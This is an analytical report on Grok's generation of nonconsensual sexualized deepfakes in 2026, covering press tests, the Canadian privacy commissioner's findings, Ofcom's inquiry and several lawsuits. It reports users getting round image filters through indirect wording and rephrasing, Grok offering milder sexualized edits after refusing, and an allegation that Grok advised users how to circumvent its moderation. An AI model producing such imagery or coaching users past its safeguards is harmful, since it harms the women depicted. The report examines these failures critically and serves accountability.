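Neither xAI nor X answered WIRED's questions, but the images and videos soon disappeared from Grok's website. X also removed the posts that linked to them, for breaking its rules. It had done much the same in April with the posts NBC News found. xAI told the Canadian office that it had begun searching social media for content that broke its rules. The links were only days old, so those searches may not have caught them yet, but xAI didn't need to search social media to find pages on its own site.

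As with NBC News's search, "dozens out of hundreds" is not a failure rate, because WIRED could see only what users had chosen to share. Users may share their most extreme creations more or less often than their other ones.

Researchers who spoke to WIRED thought that xAI's filters had reduced one kind of abuse, the undressing of real people, and such images had become noticeably less common on X. Users on Reddit and AI deepfake forums were also complaining that Grok's moderation had become stricter. Those complaints are decent evidence, because people who regularly try to make such images are likely to notice when it gets harder.

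Much of what WIRED found had a different theme. Several videos showed a partly clothed woman held captive by a giant man. A filter built to stop users from undressing someone might not catch that scenario. Users also avoided explicit words and described what they wanted indirectly, as NBC News had seen them do in April. xAI's safeguards seem to have improved most at blocking the kind of request that had caused the scandal.

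WIRED also found fully explicit videos of women who appeared to be invented. xAI allows some of this material, and its terms of service state that Grok may generate "sexual situations". This policy is harder to enforce than a ban on all explicit content, because xAI has to decide whether the woman in a video is real. If it mistakes a real woman for an invented one, Grok produces the images xAI says it prohibits.

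### How Grok compared with its rivals

WIRED also tested other chatbots with problematic requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude refused them as inappropriate. Google's Gemini refused one request but fulfilled another, producing a picture of a celebrity in a giant's hand. Henry Ajder, who has tracked explicit synthetic media for nearly a decade, told the magazine that xAI had still not brought Grok up to the standard of the other mainstream tools.

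Ajder is probably right, but this comparison may make Grok's rivals look better than they are. The requests seem to have come from material that Grok had already made. Requests that Grok refused would have left no pictures for WIRED to find, so the comparison probably included only requests that Grok had failed to refuse. To be fair to xAI, a tester would also have to test Grok with requests that had worked on ChatGPT or Gemini.

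Claude's refusal is also weak evidence about image filters. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) describes a later test in which Claude answered that it couldn't generate or edit images at all. Reuters's January comparison is more convincing because its reporters wrote their own requests and gave them to every chatbot.

### What the Canadian office had to decide

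The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada opened its inquiry on 15 January, the day after X's promise. Under the country's privacy law for businesses, it had to decide whether the companies had obtained valid consent to use people's personal information to make sexualized deepfakes. It also had to decide whether a reasonable person would think it appropriate to use that information for an image service that could make such deepfakes.

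The office reasoned that a fake picture that appears to be about a particular person counts as personal information about her, even if the body in it is invented. It held that the companies needed express consent because this kind of information is sensitive, people who post a holiday photo don't expect a stranger to use it in this way, and they can lose a job or be exposed to blackmail as a result. The companies admitted that they had no process for obtaining such consent.

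The companies argued that consent was not their responsibility. They said the user who writes the request collects and uses the information, and does so for "personal" or "artistic" purposes, which the consent rule does not cover. The office replied that X and xAI collect the photos and requests under their own privacy policies, and that they built the tool and run it as a business. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reads the decision as a warning that AI developers may be held responsible for misuse they could have foreseen.

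On the second question, the office accepted that the companies had a legitimate business interest in offering an image editor, but not in offering one that makes nonconsensual sexualized images. It conceded that checking consent might be impractical for a social network or a freely accessible chatbot, but concluded that a company unable to check consent has to stop its tool from making such images. In principle this is stricter than the Amsterdam order, which allows xAI to undress someone in an image if the person has expressly agreed.

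The office's report describes sexualized deepfakes as showing people in "sexually explicit situations", but the January counts it cites to show how many there were consisted largely of images of people in bikinis and underwear. The report therefore doesn't establish that Grok published millions of explicit images. Its legal reasoning probably still holds, because a stranger who edits a woman's photo to put her in a bikini also does so without her consent.

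### Risks the companies had called low

The inquiry's best new evidence comes from the companies' privacy impact assessments, which set out how a product could harm people's privacy and how to prevent it. X had written one for Aurora, Grok's earlier image model, but did not update it to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, about eight months after Grok Imagine replaced Aurora and two months after the flood of images. In the update, X wrote that the December incident "evidences the effectiveness of this incident response protocol". The office disagreed because it thought the companies had responded too slowly.

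xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the Grok account on X. It saw no need to, because the account merely gave people another way to use existing functions. But the account's pictures are public, and the office thought that this difference deserved an assessment of its own. Most of January's harm depended on it.

xAI's assessment did mention that people might use realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Even so, it rated the occasional generation of sexualized deepfakes a "low" risk, given the safeguards in place. One of these limited how many requests people could make without logging in, on the theory that a login would discourage abusers and let xAI ban them. The company was evidently imagining a small number of anonymous troublemakers. In January, people were tagging the Grok account from their own accounts on X, in public and by the thousand, and a limit on anonymous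 use could not have stopped any of them.

In a May filing, SpaceX warned potential investors that Grok's more permissive modes presented "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". That is far from a "low" risk, although the warning doesn't amount to an admission, because companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

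### Half of what?

In March, X told the Canadian office that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The office objected that X had not given the total, so nobody could tell how many remained.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with other evidence. The New York Times's estimate of 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days averages 200,000 a day. If X had only halved that, Grok would still have been publishing 100,000 a day, and NBC News would have had no trouble finding thousands. AI Forensics had measured a much steeper fall by the middle of January. X was probably counting something narrower, such as posts that broke its own rules, or comparing with a later and quieter period. It may even have understated its progress. Still, the office could reasonably conclude from X's own claim of a halving that the problem had not gone away.

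X said that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts as child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate imagery after reports from users in Canada, where it had about 8.8 million daily users. This was the only count X supplied, and it is a poor measure of how many images Grok made of Canadians, because a woman who never saw the picture couldn't report it and X may not have considered a bikini picture intimate. xAI provided no figures to show that its changes to the app and the website had worked.

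The office based its findings on the companies' written answers and on public sources, and its report describes no tests of Grok. Its staff could have asked Grok to edit photos of consenting colleagues, as the Reuters reporters did, and repeated the requests after each fix. That would have given the office its own figure to compare with X's "half". The office didn't need one for its main conclusion, though, because it expected the companies to prove that their safeguards worked, and they hadn't.

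### The recommendations and the replies

The office made five recommendations, and the companies rejected only the one that would have had an immediate effect on users.

| Recommendation | Deadline | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend Grok Imagine on all products until the companies show that their safeguards are sufficient | Immediately | Refused |
| Set up a formal process for foreseeing privacy problems in image generators and other new products | Six months | Accepted |
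| Have an independent auditor examine the safeguards on the Grok account, tab, app and website | Every year | Accepted |
| Show that the companies regularly look for sexualized deepfakes that got past the safeguards | Six months | Accepted |
| Report progress on warnings to users, audits and checks before release | Three months | Accepted |

The companies also promised quarterly reports with statistics. These reports and the audits are to continue until the companies have fully resolved the problem, according to *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026).

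X and xAI disagreed with the findings and said they were already taking all reasonable steps. xAI said its new measures included better detection of requests to remove or alter clothing, better real-time monitoring and better recognition of images of minors. It said it had also stopped people without a subscription from generating anything in the Imagine tab of the app and website, and limited how much they could make in the chat tab. The companies argued that these measures made it unnecessary to suspend Grok Imagine.

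The new paywall limits the free access that CBS and The Verge used in the winter, but it does nothing to stop subscribers from misusing Grok.

The office was not persuaded. It noted that the companies themselves had written that the new safeguards "will improve" xAI's ability to detect problems and that one of their aims was to improve prevention "continually over time". The office wanted evidence about the present, which these statements about the future did not provide. It classified the complaint as well-founded and unresolved.

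Whether the office was right to ask for a suspension is debatable. A suspension would have stopped every harmless edit as well, and the office had no measured failure rate to justify that. In places, it also wrote as if the safeguards had to solve the problem completely, which no image editor could do. But xAI could have ended a suspension quickly by producing good figures, and only the companies have the data. A request to suspend only edits of photos of real people would have dealt with most of the harm and been harder to refuse.

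The commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, told reporters, "They've not accepted to do this and I can't force them to do it," according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). His office can't issue fines or binding orders. It could go to court, but Dufresne called this "lengthy" and "expensive", according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

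At the same news conference, Dufresne said that there were fewer such images on X than before but that they were still available, and that the companies were still breaking the law. In the warmer prepared remarks, *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot* (2026), Dufresne called the new measures and commitments "encouraging" but added that the companies should have had safeguards in place from the start.

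The companies had also suggested leaving the matter to criminal law, since users were responsible for what they made. Dufresne answered that criminal law alone would be "reactive", because it acts only after someone has been harmed. That seems right for these images in particular, because prosecuting the person who made one doesn't remove the copies that others have saved.

### Public posts, shared links and company records

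NBC News, WIRED and the Canadian office each examined a different part of Grok's output. NBC News searched public posts on X. WIRED opened pages on Grok's website, where it could see material that might never have appeared on X, but only if someone had shared the link. The office could ask about everything, including private use, but it depended on what the companies chose to tell it.

All three sources found that the companies had improved their safeguards or that the images had become less common, but that the problem persisted. Their agreement makes these findings somewhat more credible because the sources have different weaknesses. For example, a journalist's search can miss posts with unusual wording, but that can't explain why X itself claimed a reduction of only half.

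None of these findings shows how many such images people make but never share. xAI had told the office that it couldn't count them reliably, but reviewers could estimate the number from a random sample. People's private creations are sensitive too, so the reviewers would need strict rules. The companies have agreed to have an independent auditor, who would be well placed to do this.

### One small test in the autumn

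The Center for Countering Digital Hate and AI Forensics, which produced two of the main January counts, do not seem to have published new ones since. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center, criticised xAI over WIRED's findings in June but cited his group's old estimate.

In July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). The lawsuit confirms that Grok made such images, but it is evidence about the newer safeguards only if he made them after xAI introduced those safeguards. In November Virginia and Oregon went to court over how Musk's companies had designed and launched Grok, according to Rankin, but a state's allegations can't replace a test of the safeguards either.

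The Guardian appears to have run the only published test from these months, which Tech Times UK described on 2 October. A French member of parliament had posted a photo of a Muslim woman, altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. Nobody has established which program altered it. The Guardian then asked Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to make similar changes to AI-generated portraits rather than photos of real women.

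Grok removed a woman's hijab but refused to remove a dress. It then offered to consider something less explicit, such as changing the dress to underwear or "a partial reveal". Tech Times UK doesn't report whether anyone accepted the offer, or how many times the journalists tried each request.

The refusal fits xAI's claim that Grok had become better at recognising requests to remove clothing. Offering underwear did not break any promise by xAI, because the woman was invented and xAI allows adult images of invented people. The same offer for a photo of a real woman would be a serious matter, and there is some reason to worry that Grok could make it, because in CBS's January test it treated an edit of a real reporter's photo as fictional.

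ChatGPT did much the same as Grok, removing the hijab but not the dress. Gemini at first refused to remove the hijab, on the grounds that it could not alter real people without their permission. The woman was not real, but this was the only one of these responses to raise consent. Gemini removed the hijab after the journalists rephrased the request. Grok called the hijab edit a simple "clothing/hair change". AI Forensics had given this same edit as an example of harm that rules about nudity do not cover.

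Better figures may already exist. If X and xAI kept to the Canadian schedule, they sent the office a first progress report by about September. Evidence of their monitoring is due around 11 December. They have agreed to give these documents to the office, but not to publish them.

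## Investigations and lawsuits up to December 2026

In April, eight authorities told NBC News that they were still investigating Grok's sexualized images. Canada's privacy commissioner finished its investigation in June and found that X and xAI had broken the law. The British media regulator Ofcom narrowed its case in October and hopes to say more before the end of the year. Investigations whose latest status in the table dates from April may have progressed since then.

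| Authority | What it is investigating | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Whether xAI broke state law | Opened 14 January; apparently no lawsuit by late November |
| eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator | Sexualized images made with Grok | Still investigating in April |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | Use of people's personal information | Found violations in June |
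| European Commission | X's duties under the Digital Services Act | Opened 26 January; still investigating in April |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | X's duties under the GDPR | Still investigating in April |
| Paris prosecutor | Possible crimes | Still investigating in April |
| Ofcom | X's duties under the Online Safety Act | Opened 12 January; narrowed 14 October; still open |
| Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator | Use of personal data by X and xAI | Opened 3 February; still investigating in April |

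These authorities apply different laws, so they can't all act on the same images. A data protection regulator can ask whether a company had any right to turn a woman's photo into a new picture of her, even if the new picture shows no nudity. The British data protection inquiry covers how X and xAI developed Grok and how they run it, so the regulator can also examine the Grok app and website, which the Commission's case leaves out.

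California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced the investigation on the day of X's January promise and called Grok's role in the images "shocking", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). He then sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* cites state laws on sexual deepfakes, child sexual abuse material, intimate images and unfair business practices, and gives xAI five days to confirm what it is doing. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) covered two other states' lawsuits in November. The only California action it mentioned was the January announcement, which suggests that Bonta had not sued.

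### What Ofcom can and can't investigate

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation on 12 January, two days before the promise. The Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful online content, requires X to assess the risk that its users will come across illegal material, take proportionate steps to prevent this, and quickly remove any illegal material it learns about. Such material includes child sexual abuse images and intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom therefore has to decide whether X managed these risks properly as a social network, which is a different question from whether Grok should have made a particular picture.

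The Act covers services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Act generally does not cover pictures made by a chatbot unless the chatbot searches the internet to make them, users can share them with other users of the chatbot, or they are pornographic. In the last case, the company must check users' ages. Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images.

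Since 6 February it has been illegal in Britain to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent. Someone who does either in the Grok app commits an offence, but Ofcom can't investigate xAI for making the picture.

The gap may be smaller than Ofcom thought in February. WIRED found in June that people were publishing links to their creations on Grok's website, which looks a lot like sharing them with other users. But this may not count as sharing under the Act, because anyone can open a public link without being a Grok user.

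In February Ofcom was considering a separate investigation into whether xAI kept children away from pornography. Better age checks would be worthwhile, but they would not help adult women whose faces appear in the pornography.

### Ofcom's own test of Grok

On 17 February Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X, to run in February and March. Its researchers would use Ofcom-managed accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation.

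The audit could be some of the best evidence about Grok from this period. Ofcom could repeat requests over several weeks and then use its legal powers to demand X's internal records, which no journalist could do. The audit also overlapped with the month of posts NBC News reviewed, so it might show how often Grok complied with requests, while NBC News could see only what people had posted. But it did not cover the app or the website, and Ofcom's case page gives no results from it.

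### The October decision

On 14 October Ofcom decided to focus on X's duties about illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that investigators had found a fault in how X kept pornography from children, which in certain circumstances let accounts without a verified adult owner see age-restricted material. X fixed the fault immediately, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content without making a finding. It may return to that part.

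The fault was not directly connected to the Grok reports that started the case, so the decision doesn't clear X over the sexualized images. If anything, Ofcom kept the part of the case that matters most to the women in those images.

Many of the pictures NBC News found may still fall outside what remains of Ofcom's investigation. Ofcom would first have to treat a picture of a woman in a skintight superhero costume as illegal, and such a picture can be humiliating without legally being an intimate image. Ofcom could therefore decide that X met its duties without contradicting NBC News.

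Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision. If it issues one against X, the company can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision, so a fine before 2027 looks unlikely. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In January, the British government warned that X could face a nationwide ban, CBS News reported. Ofcom has been more cautious, stressing that the law sets a high bar for the court order it would need to have internet providers block X.

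Digital Policy Alert's timeline also lists commitments on hate and terrorist content that Ofcom accepted from X in May. These commitments do not resolve any questions about Grok's images.

### Why two states used consumer law

In January, the attorneys general of 35 states and territories, including Oregon and Virginia, wrote to xAI. According to the Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI*, they wanted the company to explain how it would stop Grok from making nonconsensual intimate images, remove the existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let people on X control whether Grok could edit their content. On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against X, xAI and SpaceX.

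Oregon and Virginia are suing mainly over the companies' business conduct rather than the images themselves. According to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026), Oregon accuses the companies of misrepresenting Grok's safety features, failing to disclose risks they knew about, and using "unconscionable" business practices. Virginia makes similar claims under its own consumer protection law.

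Suing over what the companies told the public lets the states avoid much of the argument about whether Section 230 applies. This federal law generally protects American internet companies from liability for what their users post, but lawyers disagree about whether it also protects a company whose own AI made the picture. The states also don't have to establish, for each picture, whether the woman shown had consented.

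Virginia has to show that the companies misled people. It argues that X's January statements about its new restrictions were "false, deceptive or misleading", partly because users could still make nonconsensual sexualized images in the app and on the website. X can answer that its promise mentioned neither the app nor the website. That is a better defense against a charge of lying than of misleading, since an accurate statement can still mislead by leaving out something important. Few people who heard that Grok would stop undressing women would have guessed that this depended on which version of Grok someone used.

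Both states want court orders to stop the alleged practices, civil penalties, and the profits the companies made from them. Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each willful violation and plans to prove the number at trial. The total will depend heavily on how the court counts violations, since the penalty would be $250,000 for a hundred and $2.5 billion for a million. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, refers to millions of Virginians with accounts on X. In May SpaceX told potential investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal complaints, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). Only some of those complaints concern Grok.

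### Were weak safeguards a business choice?

Virginia's most serious allegation is that xAI made Grok permissive on purpose. The state claims that Musk led a decision to use sexual content to set Grok apart from its rivals, and that for the companies "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, made much the same accusation in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026).

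Some of the evidence for this is thin. Virginia notes that xAI marketed Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other AI systems rejected. But Grok was a text chatbot in 2023, and that marketing is weak evidence of how xAI designed an image editor two years later. Even the "spicy" mode doesn't prove that xAI wanted people to sexualize real women, because the company's rules prohibited pornographic pictures of them.

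Grok's published system prompt, the standing instructions that xAI gives the chatbot, is more damaging. Rankin quotes Virginia's claim that the instructions included "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. The statement is literally true, since an 18-year-old is both a teenager and an adult, but it is a strange default for a tool that can make sexual images, because wrongly refusing to make a picture of an adult does far less harm than making one of a child.

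Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate standard protections: pre-release tests by people trying to misuse it, filters on requests and results, outside evaluations, and monitoring of the tricks users developed. The companies told the Canadian office that they had both kinds of filter, so the dispute will probably be about whether the protections were adequate. Reuters's January test helps the states on this point, because three competing chatbots refused requests that Grok often fulfilled. This shows that better protection was possible, although it doesn't explain why xAI didn't have it.

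Virginia also overstates its case in places. It argues that the paywall "simply made that generation profitable", but AI Forensics recorded a steep fall in the share of revealing images around the time the paywall took effect.

### What the numbers in the lawsuits show

Oregon cites the companies' reports to the American tip line for child exploitation as evidence that they knew about the problem. According to its complaint, xAI had submitted more than 135,000 reports since the beginning of 2025, and fewer than one in ten initially contained enough information for investigators to act on. Reports from xAI and X together rose 88 percent, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026.

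The criticism of the reports' poor quality is fair, because investigators can't do much with a report that lacks basic details. The increase in reports is harder to interpret, because X also reports material unrelated to Grok, and companies that look harder during a scandal will find more. It would help to know how many of the January reports concerned images Grok had made.

Both states also rely on the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of three million sexualized images. The Record reports that the lawsuits give the period as "just eight days", but the Center's estimate covered eleven days, from 29 December to 8 January. Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI Allow Grok to Enable Digital Sexual* also gives eleven days, and the City of Baltimore used the same dates as the Center in its March complaint.

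Oregon seems to have used the right period too. Silverman reports the correct dates from its complaint, along with rates of 190 sexualized images a minute and one that appeared to show a child about every 41 seconds. Those rates match the totals only over eleven days. Over eight days, the same totals would mean about 260 images a minute and one that appeared to show a child every 30 seconds. The mistake may come from Virginia's complaint or from The Record's summary of it, perhaps through confusion with the end date of 8 January. It doesn't change the total, but it overstates Grok's rate by more than a third.

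A more important error is the claim, which The Record attributes to the two attorneys general, that Grok's images had victimized millions of people. The Center counted images, not people, and users often asked for several pictures of the same woman.

The plaintiffs also cite the Center's finding that nearly 30 percent of the sexualized images of children it identified were still public a week or more later. That is about 30 of the 101 such images in the Center's sample, not 30 percent of the estimated 23,000, but it is still a bad result for a company that declared "zero tolerance".

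### The claim that Grok can still do it

Both states allege that Grok can still make nonconsensual sexualized images and that it "even advises users how to circumvent" its own moderation. If the states can prove this with recent tests, those tests would be the most important new evidence in either case, because hardly anyone has published any since June.

For now, the claim that Grok gave advice on getting round a filter is an allegation. Both lawsuits draw heavily on investigations by news organisations, as Rankin notes, and most of those date from the first half of the year. In the Guardian's autumn test, Grok refused to remove an invented woman's dress but offered to consider underwear. This gives the claim some support, though suggesting a milder picture is not quite the same as explaining how to get round a filter.

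To win a court order against future violations, the states will probably want evidence of what Grok does now. A court could make the companies hand over their own test results, which would be more useful than another list of examples from X.

### The company blames "bad actors"

xAI answered that the people who used Grok Imagine to make this material had deliberately broken its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Its software now screens every prompt before Grok makes an image and checks every result afterwards, according to the statement, and the company reports offenders to the police.

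Using Grok to make sexual images of children is a serious crime. Masnick and Bode (2026), who write for the technology blog Techdirt, note that police have arrested several people for it, in some cases after reports from X. A company that helps catch such people deserves some credit.

The reply is a weak explanation of what happened in January, though. The Reuters reporters got their pictures without circumventing anything, and the Canadian office did not think the companies had acted promptly. The Amsterdam court had also rejected much the same argument in March.

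The reply also largely doesn't address the states' legal argument. If the companies told consumers that Grok had strong safeguards and it didn't, some users' bad intentions would not make that statement accurate. The companies would do better to show that their safeguards stopped most attempts, which would require publishing the figures that X declined to give the Canadian office.

The claim about checking every result is still useful, because X's April statement mentioned only prompt filters. But the company says its protections are designed to refuse "explicit images of minors or real people", which again leaves out images of people in bikinis.

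### Baltimore, the class actions and Ashley St. Clair

Several other American lawsuits began earlier in the year, and none appears to have reached trial.

Baltimore sued on 24 March and is the largest city to have done so, according to its lawyers (Insurance Journal, 2026). Like the two states, it relies on consumer protection law, and it seeks penalties, restitution and an order to stop the alleged practices. The city argues that X's and xAI's rules against nonconsensual sexual content were deceptive because the companies broke those rules themselves, through Grok. This argument is stronger than an ordinary complaint about moderation, because a website's rules may be sincere even if users break them, but that is much harder to claim when the website's own chatbot broke them in public for days.

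The city also describes Grok as the creator of the images rather than a passive tool, because a user could supply a few words and the model would generate the rest. If a court agrees, Section 230 would be less likely to protect the companies. They would presumably respond that Grok made images only when users asked for them.

Two class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many others, are before the federal court for northern California. The first, the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) of 23 January, centres on women depicted in Grok's public posts. It accuses xAI of knowing the danger to women and girls and choosing to profit from it, as Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports. Three anonymous plaintiffs, two of them minors, filed the second on 16 March. Their *Class Action Complaint* (Jane Doe 1 and others, 2026) names only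 xAI's companies as defendants, not X.

People can join a class action only if their claims have enough in common. That may be hard to show here, because one woman's followers may have seen a Grok image of her in a bikini, while another woman may never have seen the explicit video made of her. The companies could also argue that consent differs from picture to picture.

Several plaintiffs were alleging in November that Grok had made nude images from photos taken when they were children, according to *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026). Those allegations are much more serious than most of what researchers counted on X in January. If they are true, the debate over whether X's promises covered towels and sports bras is irrelevant to these cases.

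Ashley St. Clair argues in a January lawsuit that Grok is a defective product. She alleges that Grok agreed to stop making sexualized images of her and then made many more, and that X retaliated by cutting off the income from her account. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can owe damages for a dangerous defect even if it was not careless. St. Clair would have to persuade a court that a chatbot counts as a product and that the fault lay in its design, not just in how people used it.

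Her approach could matter to women who get much less public attention. They often can't identify the stranger who typed the request, and even if they can, he may have no money to pay damages. A successful claim against xAI would avoid both problems.

### What the Take It Down Act requires

The Take It Down Act, a federal law from 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. It also gave platforms a year to set up a way for people to have such images removed. That duty became enforceable in May 2026, as the Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026) had said in January it would.

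Under the Take It Down Act, a woman who finds an intimate image of herself on X can now send the company a signed request that identifies the image and states that she did not consent. X must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. If X doesn't, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can take action against it. The woman can't sue X under the Act herself.

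Most images without nudity fall outside the law, which covers images of uncovered private parts, certain images involving sexual fluids, and images of sexually explicit conduct. A picture without visible nudity could occasionally qualify, for example if it showed a sexual act partly hidden by clothing. But a picture of a woman in a bikini, a towel or a tight costume would not normally qualify, even if she clearly objected. X would therefore not have had to remove most of the images NBC News found, even if the removal duty had already applied in April. The duty could cover the explicit images that WIRED found in June, at least where users had posted them on X.

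It is less certain that the duty applies to Grok's own app and website. The Act is aimed mainly at services that give users a forum for their content, such as X. People use the Grok app mostly to talk to a chatbot, though xAI's pages of shared images make the website look a little more like a forum.

The Act also does not stop Grok from making the image. The woman has to find it before she can report it, and X then has to look only for identical copies. Someone who still has the original photo could ask Grok for a slightly different version, and she would have to file a new removal request.
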